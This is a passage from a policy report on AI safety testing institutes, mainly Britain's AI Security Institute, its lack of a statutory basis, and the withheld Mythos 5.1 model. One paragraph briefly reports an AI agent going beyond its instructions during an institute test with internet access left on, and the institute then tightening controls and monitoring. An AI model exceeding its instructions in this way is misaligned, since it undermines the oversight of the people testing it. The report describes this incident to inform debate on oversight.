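Companies let the centre test their models partly because they gain from it, as OpenAI did when the centre found flaws in ChatGPT Agent. If such a finding could lead to a fine or a blocked release, a company would still want to know about the flaw but might prefer to look for it on its own first.

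Supporters of regulation reply that voluntary cooperation is too weak to be worth protecting. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The SAFE AI Act would replace them with compulsory access. Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A company that must admit evaluators by law is less able to shut them out as punishment for an unwelcome result.

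The other approach is to keep regulation at a distance from the testers. H.R. 9363 does this by banning the use of companies' information against them. The June draft made the centre an overseer, but it included almost the same ban and put private auditors between the centre and the companies. The ban covered whatever companies gave the centre in the course of the director's duties, which included reviewing audits and referring violations for enforcement. A court would probably have let the enforcement sections override the ban, but a company deciding what to volunteer could not have been sure.

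Trahan's office also justified using private auditors by saying they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". They could certainly pay staff more than NIST does. But the industry barely exists yet, and the July bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether there are enough of these firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, observed that a government team might be both quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

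Companies have not refused regulation outright, but a company can support government testing without wanting the tester to have the power to block a release. Anthropic, which has a testing agreement with the centre, circulated a draft bill in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.

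Supporters of compulsory access have the better argument about access to models, because a legal right is worth more than an agreement that either side can end. It is less clear that a law can secure the other benefits testers get from cooperation, such as an engineer's unprompted report that a model behaved strangely. The European AI Office may provide some evidence, since it already has powers over developers.

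CAISI would also need enough staff to carry out a mandate. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a check before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", because the centre would have to keep up with every frontier model. The 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act took effect would give the centre time to hire, if Congress provided the money. For most of that period, it would still depend on companies' voluntary cooperation while preparing to regulate them.

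## Britain's promised AI bill and its delays, 2024 to 2026

The British government promised a single bill that would regulate AI companies and give its institute a basis in statute. Ministers never published the bill. Each time they put off regulating companies, they also put off the institute's statutory basis, for reasons that had little to do with the institute.

### What Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", a pledge quoted in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). The pledge did not mention the institute. In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers. The list of bills that ministers published with the speech did not include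 one on AI.

Nine days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, added the institute to the plan in a statement. He promised that the legislation would place requirements on developers and give the institute a statutory footing and permanent remit. He described the proposals as "highly targeted". They would apply to the few companies building the most powerful models and create no new rules for people who use AI. He also said a consultation would follow "shortly".

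Kyle's statement covered the institute's existence and mission, two of the five things a statute can set. He also promised some powers over companies but did not say who would hold them. He did not mention the institute's budget or staffing rules.

Kyle did not say in July that the institute would become independent of ministers. A statutory footing does not imply independence, because an act can name a unit inside a department and leave it under a minister's direction. At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, he went substantially further than he had in Parliament. The newspaper reported that the bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, free to act in the public's interest. He did not say who would appoint the institute's head or set its budget.

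The duties the bill would have placed on companies are also uncertain. Kyle had spoken of requiring frontier laboratories to "release their safety data". Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* described a stronger duty to provide models to the institute for testing. The institute could then look for problems that a company had missed or preferred not to look for, rather than seeing only the results of tests the company chose to run.

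The phrase "statutory footing" caused some confusion. Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued in PoliticsHome that everyone knew the institute needed a statutory footing and regulatory powers, and quoted Kyle as agreeing. The passage she quoted was about putting the voluntary codes for AI companies on a statutory footing. Kyle also wanted a statutory footing for the institute, but he had not said that it should become a regulator.

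### How the bill slipped

In late February 2025, the month ministers renamed the institute, Computing reported that they had delayed the bill until the summer at the earliest because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration. This was the first postponement with a date attached. Two Labour sources gave the Guardian different accounts of the bill's progress. One said there were still "no hard proposals". The other said a bill had been ready before Christmas, but ministers were reluctant to introduce it in case it made Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both could be right if officials had drafted a bill that ministers never adopted. If the second source was right, ministers were already hesitating before Trump took office.

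In June 2025 the Guardian reported that the AI bill had been delayed further and would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which its sources expected in spring 2026. Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety. Ministers had spent months fighting the House of Lords over a separate data bill, to which peers kept adding a duty on AI companies to disclose the copyrighted works they had used. A promise to settle the matter in a later AI bill helped to end that fight.

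Replacing the narrow bill with a wider one hurt the institute's chances of gaining a statutory basis. The narrow bill of 2024 would have affected a handful of companies, most of them American. The wider one would have had to satisfy newspapers, musicians, publishers and the technology industry, and ministers had no proposal that satisfied them all. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that neither the creative industries nor the technology industry had supported the government's earlier approach to copyright, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government had set out a new plan in March, and work on it was to continue "over the summer and beyond". A bill that depended on a copyright settlement would therefore still have been delayed two years after the election.

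Ministers continued to promise legislation, and Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the commitment in the summer of 2025. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle that September, and Olney pointed out that the department had by then produced neither a bill nor the consultation on frontier AI. Olney had asked in a written question when the consultation would begin, and the answer gave no date.

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. This was more serious than the earlier delays, which had kept the bill in the government's plans. Ministers instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let businesses try out new products under relaxed rules. In a Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the AI bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

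Late in Keir Starmer's premiership, the government did some work on making tests of advanced models compulsory. The work lapsed in 2026 without producing a bill, so nobody outside government can tell whether the institute or a minister would have had the power to demand a model for testing. In the June debate, Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would require testing before release. Baroness Lloyd, the minister replying, did not address the question in her speech.

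Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. On 16 July a peer asked whether Burnham supported the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. The minister talked about regulators' funding and skills but did not answer the question.

### The case for waiting, and the replies

In June, Lloyd argued mainly that because AI is a general-purpose technology, the government should regulate most AI systems where people use them. A medicines regulator understands the risks of an AI tool that analyses drugs better than a single AI regulator would. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 regulators in writing for plans to enable safe uses of AI in their sectors.

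This is a reasonable argument against a single set of rules for every use of AI, but Labour had not promised one. Kyle's proposals applied to a few developers and expressly avoided new rules for users. When Lord Harper, a Conservative, pressed Lloyd to explain why the government had changed its approach, she repeated the point about sectors. Harper contributed to the misunderstanding by describing the original commitment as cross-sector, but no one in the debate explained why ministers had dropped a bill about frontier developers.

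Critics replied that some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, gave the example of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of what it could do. A company that cared more about profit might have released it. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly argued that existing law falls mainly on those who deploy AI. Regulators have no power to test a system before release, or to block its release if they find the risk unacceptable.

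Ministers also pointed to the cooperation the institute already gets from companies. Lloyd told peers that the institute had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer (one who sits with no party), said the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to an early version of Mythos for safety testing. Lord Young, a Conservative, thought this showed that companies have a commercial incentive to take safety seriously. The voluntary system has produced better access than a sceptic would have predicted in 2023, but it leaves the institute dependent on each company's continued goodwill, and Watson's objection applies to companies that are unwilling to cooperate.

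The bill was reportedly delayed in early 2025 because of relations with Washington, but that reason has since weakened. In the week of the June 2026 debate, Trump issued an order under which the US government would vet powerful new models before release. Alexander told peers that the order made this compulsory. Lord Taylor, who sits outside the main parties, treated it as voluntary and asked the minister to go a step further than the Americans. Taylor's reading fits better with the fact that the US centre still lacks power over companies. Under either reading, it had become harder to argue that Washington would be outraged by government testing.

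By December ministers worried more about access to technology than about offending Trump. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that British rules could cut the country off from models developed abroad. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, and thought Britain needed access to advanced models to defend itself against the risks they create. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) covered the same interview.

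That is the government's best argument, because a developer could delay a new model in Britain without losing much. Lord Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, had offered some evidence against it in June. The British competition authority had just imposed binding requirements on Google's search business, and Google responded by giving publishers more control over their work worldwide. The comparison is imperfect, because Google would be very reluctant to withdraw a business as long established as search. Reynolds also does not seem to have distinguished between a duty to give the institute a few weeks with a model and a power to forbid its release, though the duty would be much less likely to drive a company away.

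Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued for patience on different grounds. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and presented the institute as one such institution. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in the early factories achieved little until the country appointed four factory inspectors in 1833.

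The history supports him only in part. Parliament created those inspectors in the Factory Act of 1833, which also gave them the right to enter mills. The institute has expertise but no statutory basis or right of entry. The example better supports the conclusion that expertise and legal powers are most useful together.

None of these arguments justifies refusing the institute a short act of its own. An act that established it, gave it a mission and put no duties on companies would give no developer a reason to avoid Britain. Members of Congress from both parties were trying to pass something similar for the American centre, so Washington could hardly have objected. The institute also has unusually strong support in both main British parties. Harper and Lord Markham, both Conservatives, praised it in June, and Burnham later credited Rishi Sunak with founding it.

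Ministers may have feared that Parliament would add to a short bill. Parliament can amend a bill on any matter within its scope, and the Lords had been persistent in the fight over the data bill. MPs who wanted compulsory testing would have tried to add it. No minister has publicly given this reason, but it would explain why a bill covering only the institute never went forward.

### Lord Holmes's bill and other proposals

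Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative backbencher, introduced the best-known AI bill before Parliament in these years, the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, in November 2023, the same month that the institute began work. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but the general election stopped it before the Commons could consider it. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025. It was a private member's bill, brought by an individual member without the government's backing. Such bills seldom become law unless ministers give them time, and this one lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in spring 2026.

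The bill would have required a minister to create an AI Authority, whose main task would have been to coordinate other regulators. The authority would have made sure they took account of AI, looked for gaps between their responsibilities, reviewed existing laws and monitored risks across the economy. It would also have accredited independent auditors. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer and let those auditors examine their systems.

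Holmes's authority would have been very different from the institute. A bank that used AI to assess loans would have dealt with the authority, or with a regulator that it coordinated, while the institute has no reason to deal with a bank. The authority would have had no duty to test whether a frontier model can help someone make a biological weapon. If Parliament had passed the bill, ministers could still have closed the institute, and its remit would have partly overlapped with that of the new statutory authority. The bill did not require ministers to merge the two, though they might have done so.

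When Holmes opened the debate in June 2026, he argued that citizens and businesses need a cross-sector bill for clarity, consistency and coherence. His examples were people whom AI had rejected for jobs without their knowledge, and artists whose work companies had used without consent. Even a well-staffed testing institute would do little about most of these present harms.

Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to protect the institute by making it an independent statutory body. It would test advanced systems before and after release and advise the government and Parliament. He was unlucky in the ballot that gives peers the chance to introduce such bills early in a session. The institute was then a unit of the technology department and later moved to the Cabinet Office. Tarassenko warned that a future government with different views on AI could "decide overnight to repurpose it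 or even shut it down altogether". He also thought a statute would show other countries that Britain's commitment was permanent.

His proposal comes closest to testing what legal standing alone can do. It would have addressed the threat he described, since a hostile government would have had to win a vote in Parliament to abolish the institute. But he seems to have left open whether companies would have to cooperate. He hoped that ministers would act on the institute's advice, if necessary through "Henry VIII powers", which allow them to change an act of Parliament by regulation. Quite a few of his fellow peers would dislike this because it would be quick.

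In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a proposal closer to Holmes's. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator with strong sanctions.

| | Government's plan, 2024 | Holmes's AI Authority | Tarassenko's proposal | Human rights committee's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Testing and safety of the most powerful models | Coordinating existing regulators | Testing advanced systems and giving advice | Overseeing AI harms across the economy |
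| The existing institute | Gets a statutory footing | Unchanged | Becomes an independent statutory body | No change proposed |
| Duties on companies | On a few frontier developers | On businesses that develop, deploy or use AI | Not specified | Graded by risk, with some uses banned |
| Independent of ministers | Promised in November 2024, without details | A separate body | Yes | Yes |

There is more than one proposed AI bill, though supporters of these schemes often speak of "an AI bill". Parliament could pass either Holmes's bill or the committee's without changing the institute. Harper, who admired the institute, opposed a single AI regulator and preferred a short act requiring existing regulators to follow common principles. He also worried about speed, and did not want to be discussing the legislation seven years later, as he said had happened with the Online Safety Act.

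### Pressure and postponement in the autumn of 2026

Calls for legislation grew in September. On the 7th, researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament asked for a statutory footing for the institute, licences for advanced AI, and safeguards in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). In its report a week later, the human rights committee complained that companies deal with the institute voluntarily and that "it has no statutory power".

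The government was cautious even about statements of principle. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported on 22 September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory measures before release.

Narayan resisted a bill more openly. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told the Labour conference he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because the country lacks the computing infrastructure to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners,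 but that is not a ban. The dangerous models that Britain is likely to face will also come from abroad, and British copyright law provides no way to test them.

On 12 October Narayan softened his position a little and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He did not say that it was necessary yet.

At a session in Parliament that month, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which a bill would cover, urged British lawmakers to regulate AI, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic закликали британських законодавців регулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wired report. This weakens the claim that any British law would endanger access, since the two companies are among the developers whose models ministers most fear losing. It does not refute the claim, because a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a particular duty, as Anthropic's draft bill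 in Washington showed the same month.

In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also called for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British law. Two days later the government replied to the human rights committee, six days after the two-month deadline. Ministers emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as Lloyd had in June.

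Burnham changed the tone on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read from a letter that the institute had sent him the day before, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute's staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities might outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts who checked developers might work inside the laboratories.

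That suggestion resembles the SAFE AI Act in Congress, but Burnham did not propose to put it into British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, when asked whether there would be an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree common principles first. He hopes to get that agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might need some safeguards sooner, but set no timetable for a bill.

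According to the official account, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will publish proposals for international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Burnham was therefore giving it a larger role without changing its legal position. The only legislation he promised was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he admitted does not fully deal with AI. The only amendment he announced concerned whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

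The political journalist Shehab Khan responded that "Principles are not laws" (*The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, 2026). That is true, though Burnham's order of events has some logic. A developer can launch elsewhere if Britain alone demands access to its model, but would have nowhere comparable to go if all the G20 countries did. But such agreements take a long time and often end in vague language, and Britain would be asking others to accept independent checks that it does not require at home.

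On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in a speech in Doha that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before release. She compared this with the compulsory safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day Reynolds rejected a British law that would require such access.

Waiting for the G20 also uses up much of the time Labour has left. Parliament must dissolve by July 2029. If ministers wait until the summit in November 2027, they will have about 20 months to hold the consultation that Kyle promised, draft a bill and get it through both Houses. A short bill for the institute alone would need much less time and would not require any other country's agreement.

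## What happened to the UK institute without a statute

Since 2025 British ministers have renamed the institute, changed its emphasis and moved it to another department, all without a vote in Parliament. They have also increased its funding. Its worst setback came in September 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful model that the institute had not tested, and the institute had no power to penalise the company.

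### The new name and what it left out

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 and reported it to Parliament ten days later in a written statement, on which MPs do not vote. The change from "Safety" to "Security" came less than four months before the US government dropped "Safety" from the name of its own institute. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said the new name better reflected what the staff had "always focussed on". He meant risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer systems, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department dealt with elsewhere.

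The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the ministers' announcement in November 2023 that the institute would explore every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI altogether. Kyle therefore removed part of the remit, although the staff had probably spent most of their time on dangerous capabilities anyway. He also added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and the institute would build closer ties with the Defence Ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

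The change was narrower than the new name suggests. In his statement, Kyle repeated a warning from the International AI Safety Report that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from their misuse. This still allowed for research on loss of control, which remains a large part of the institute's concerns.

The timing suggests that ministers had Donald Trump in mind when they renamed the institute, though they never said so. Trump had taken office less than four weeks earlier, and the subjects Kyle disowned were the ones that most annoyed Republicans. The delay to the AI bill, reported later that month, had the same suspected cause. The government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. Ministers evidently accepted that the government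 would seek a company's help while testing its models.

An act could have slowed Kyle down. If Parliament had fixed the institute's name and listed bias among its subjects, he would have needed a bill to change either, though Labour's majority would presumably have passed it. If the act had fixed the name but only told the institute to study the risks of advanced AI, he would have needed a bill to change the name but not to drop bias.

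### Money and staff

The institute has grown since its predecessor, the taskforce, started in 2023 with £100 million. In the Spending Review of June 2025, the institute received £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came out of £2 billion for the government's plan to expand the use of AI. The review set departments' budgets for three years of day-to-day spending and four years of investment, so the institute's share works out at between £60 million and £80 million a year. The Associated Press implied about the lower figure when it said that the American centre had an eighth of the British budget.

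In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million, increasing the Spending Review funding by half. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which may share some of the institute's work on biological threats. The title of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) shows that ministers wanted people to see the money as part of a plan for growth. That has been a good way to get funding, but it ties the institute's budget to a policy that a later chancellor may not support.

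The institute had two dozen researchers in February 2024. Neither Kyle's statement nor the government's account of the 2026 move gives a headcount, but an American trade group said the institute had ten times as many staff as the US centre in early 2026.

Its output also supports this conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told MPs about results that the institute had published in May. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the most recent models were improving even faster. Measuring a trend like that requires a steady supply of models and people to test them.

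A Conservative prime minister founded the institute and two Labour prime ministers kept and funded it, though no law required any of them to do so. Meanwhile, the American centre's budget stayed at $10 million. An act might not have secured more money for the UK institute, since British acts that create public bodies rarely name a sum and usually leave the budget to ministers and Parliament's annual votes on spending.

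### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, soon after becoming prime minister, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, covers the institute in half a sentence. It says that the Cabinet Office will lead on getting the civil service to use AI and that, "to deliver this step change", AI strategy, AI adoption and the institute will move there.

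This is an odd reason to move a body that tests models for dangers. The move also puts the testers in the same department as the officials whose job is to spread AI through government. Nothing suggests that this has affected the institute's results, but an act creating an independent body would have kept the testers separate from those officials.

Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, called the reorganisation a mistake. Writing for the Institute for Government, a think tank, she argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Changes like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, adjusted salaries and lost working time. The new minister for AI also had to divide his time between two departments.

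The move probably caused the institute little disruption because it moved as a unit. Its remit does not seem to have changed. In September Kanishka Narayan, the new minister, described its job much as ministers had in 2023. Neither the renaming nor the move came with an announcement of a new head. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

The institute also gained more direct access to the prime minister. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to Burnham on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and he read from the letter to senior MPs the next day. When the institute was a directorate of DSIT, its warnings would more likely have gone to the technology secretary first. But this access depends on the prime minister wanting to hear from the institute.

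The move also complicated the institute's relations with Parliament. In July the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute, and for almost two months nobody confirmed the request. The institute then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to Henry de Zoete on 7 September that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". Liam Byrne's committee oversees the business department, but the institute by then belonged to the Cabinet Office, which probably made matters worse.

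The timing was poor because, that summer, an AI agent had gone beyond its instructions in one of the institute's own tests, in which staff had deliberately left internet access on. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published its findings, and was now tightening its controls on internet access and monitoring its tests in real time. It seems to have handled the incident well, but it investigated itself, and no law required it to publish the results or to report to MPs at all.

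### The model the institute did not get

Until the autumn of 2026, ministers' best argument for voluntary testing was the access the institute had. Anthropic gave it the unreleased Mythos model in April, and the institute published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

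On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original model. The Financial Times reported that the institute had not received the new model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper described this as the first time a major model had been kept from the institute before launch.

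In 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what the companies had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit. Rowe noted in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, IT Pro claimed only that the institute had not been left out of testing an Anthropic model before.

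Anthropic gave no public explanation and did not answer IT Pro's request for comment. The Cabinet Office did not dispute the report or criticise the company. A spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release only the week before.

Byrne's letter of 7 September was about the meeting. The minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne on 23 September about regulation in general, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. Neither letter mentions Mythos 5.1, so the institute's dealings with MPs add little to the public account, which rests on press reports.

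The institute finally appeared before the committee on 13 October, alongside senior officials. Earlier in the session, MPs had questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

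People drew different lessons from the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, thought it was "just the start" and that a British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than another two years was "unserious". He thought Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset and might see foreign institutes that want early access as trying to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, said that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Preston Byrne, a lawyer writing from an American point of view, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Kyle had made a point of saying in 2025 that the institute had little to do with speech, but this doesn't seem to have helped much.

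Some evidence also weighed against drawing broad conclusions from one model. OpenAI had just let the institute test its own model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks, did not have Mythos 5.1 either, so Anthropic had not singled Britain out. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic was plainly willing to let outsiders examine its work, but it was choosing which outsiders could do so.

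### Washington's part in it

The evidence for a wider pattern became much stronger later in September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

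The request may also explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. British officials suspected from the start that American companies were complying with the administration's wishes. But the press reports do not establish that the White House made the request before 1 September, and Anthropic has not commented.

Trump's order of early June had already provided for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner", with a classified threshold for which models counted. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the arrangement. That seems fair, because a company that sells to the American government and needs its goodwill will think hard before refusing.

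Washington had also shown that it could do more than make requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and friendly countries' cyber defenders. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it.

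British ministers responded to the September request with diplomacy, and it worked. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the institute's scientists were by then evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. The Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, though he credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

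The voluntary system recovered within about six weeks, faster than Parliament could have passed a law, but not in time for Mythos 5.1. Testing before release is meant to find problems while the company can still fix them or hold the model back, and by October Anthropic's partners had been using that model for weeks.

Narayan was careful about how long the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was unusually frank about the institute's position. Britain had the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but officials in another country could interrupt its work with a request.

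### What the business committee recommended

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had taken on science and innovation in the July reorganisation, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It called the institute's work "invaluable" and found that this work had depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and the institute's ability to attract talented people. The committee wanted the government to protect and strengthen both.

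The institute "is not a regulator", they wrote, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees. Mythos 5.1 is an example of only the first problem. The other two could arise even if the institute had a model on its computers for a month, because it could still have no say in what happened next.

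The committee found ten gaps in British law and recommended action on each. It sensibly listed the lack of a right of access to models separately from the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment, since a government may want the first without the second. The other gaps include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The institute's lack of a statutory basis is not among the ten, although campaigners had asked for one in Parliament two months earlier. The committee was evidently more concerned about what the institute could do than about whether a minister might close it.

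The committee argued that the government cannot manage AI safety without assembling the right skills, and that it must "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its expertise. A statute could help somewhat by letting the institute set its own pay outside civil service rules, but it could not stop a researcher from accepting a better offer from Anthropic. Access and talent also depend on each other. People who want to study the most advanced models before anyone else will not stay long at an institute that has to wait for the public release, and companies have less reason to share models with an institute whose best people have left.

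The MPs did not think legislation for the institute would be enough. They recommended targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The government customarily has two months to reply, so its response is due by mid-January.

### Permanence and a right of access

If Parliament had passed a short act in 2025 that established the institute and gave it a permanent remit but placed no duties on companies, Anthropic could still have released Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute. Anthropic could also have withheld the model from the independent body that Lord Tarassenko wanted, unless the act founding that body had obliged developers to cooperate. Independence might have made access slightly harder to regain, because the institute got it back through negotiations between governments,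 and ministers may push harder for a unit of their own department than for an arm's-length body.

Permanence would have protected the institute from being closed, renamed or absorbed. Closure has not been a serious danger in Britain so far, and every prime minister since 2023 has supported the institute. That could change quickly, as Tarassenko warned, but the institute's troubles in its first three years had a different cause.

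A right of access would have been more useful. Under such a law, a developer would have to give the institute a model some weeks before offering it in Britain, or face a fine. When the White House asked Anthropic to hold a model back, the company could have replied that British law left it no choice. Agreeing to the request would have been much harder if it meant breaking the law in a large market. The two governments might also have compromised, since the White House wanted American officials to go first and did not ask for the British to be excluded permanently.

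The law might not have covered Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model only to approved partners, so a duty triggered by a public launch would not have applied, and a duty triggered by supplying British customers would have applied only if some of those partners were in Britain. To be sure of covering such a model, Parliament would have had to base the duty on the model's capabilities and apply it to any developer that does business in the country.

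The committee put the problem of jurisdiction rather strongly when it said that most developers of the most advanced models are "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". Parliament cannot easily compel a company in San Francisco to act there, but it can set conditions for doing business in Britain, as it does for foreign carmakers and banks. Its power over a developer therefore rises roughly with the value of that developer's British business. It has much less power over a Chinese company that publishes an open-weight model and has no British business to lose. The institute can download and test such a model, but only after its public release.

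A binding American order is the hardest case. If the June ban had still been in force, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving Mythos 5 to British testers and British law by refusing. It would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, and might have withdrawn the model from Britain to avoid the fine. British companies and cyber defenders would then have lost a tool that the Americans still had, the outcome ministers say they fear most.

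A British access law would therefore have helped most in a case like that of September 2026, when the US government had made a request rather than given an order. It would also have helped in the simpler case of a company that wanted to avoid an awkward test result and could not blame a foreign government.

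## South Korea and the European Union: two bodies with a basis in law

South Korea and the European Union have both passed AI laws that name a public body responsible for AI safety, which the executive had already set up in each case. The South Korean law does little more than recognise its institute, but the European law gives its office powers that the British institute lacks. These include the power to demand access to a model, and a company that refuses can be fined.

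### A law that permits an institute

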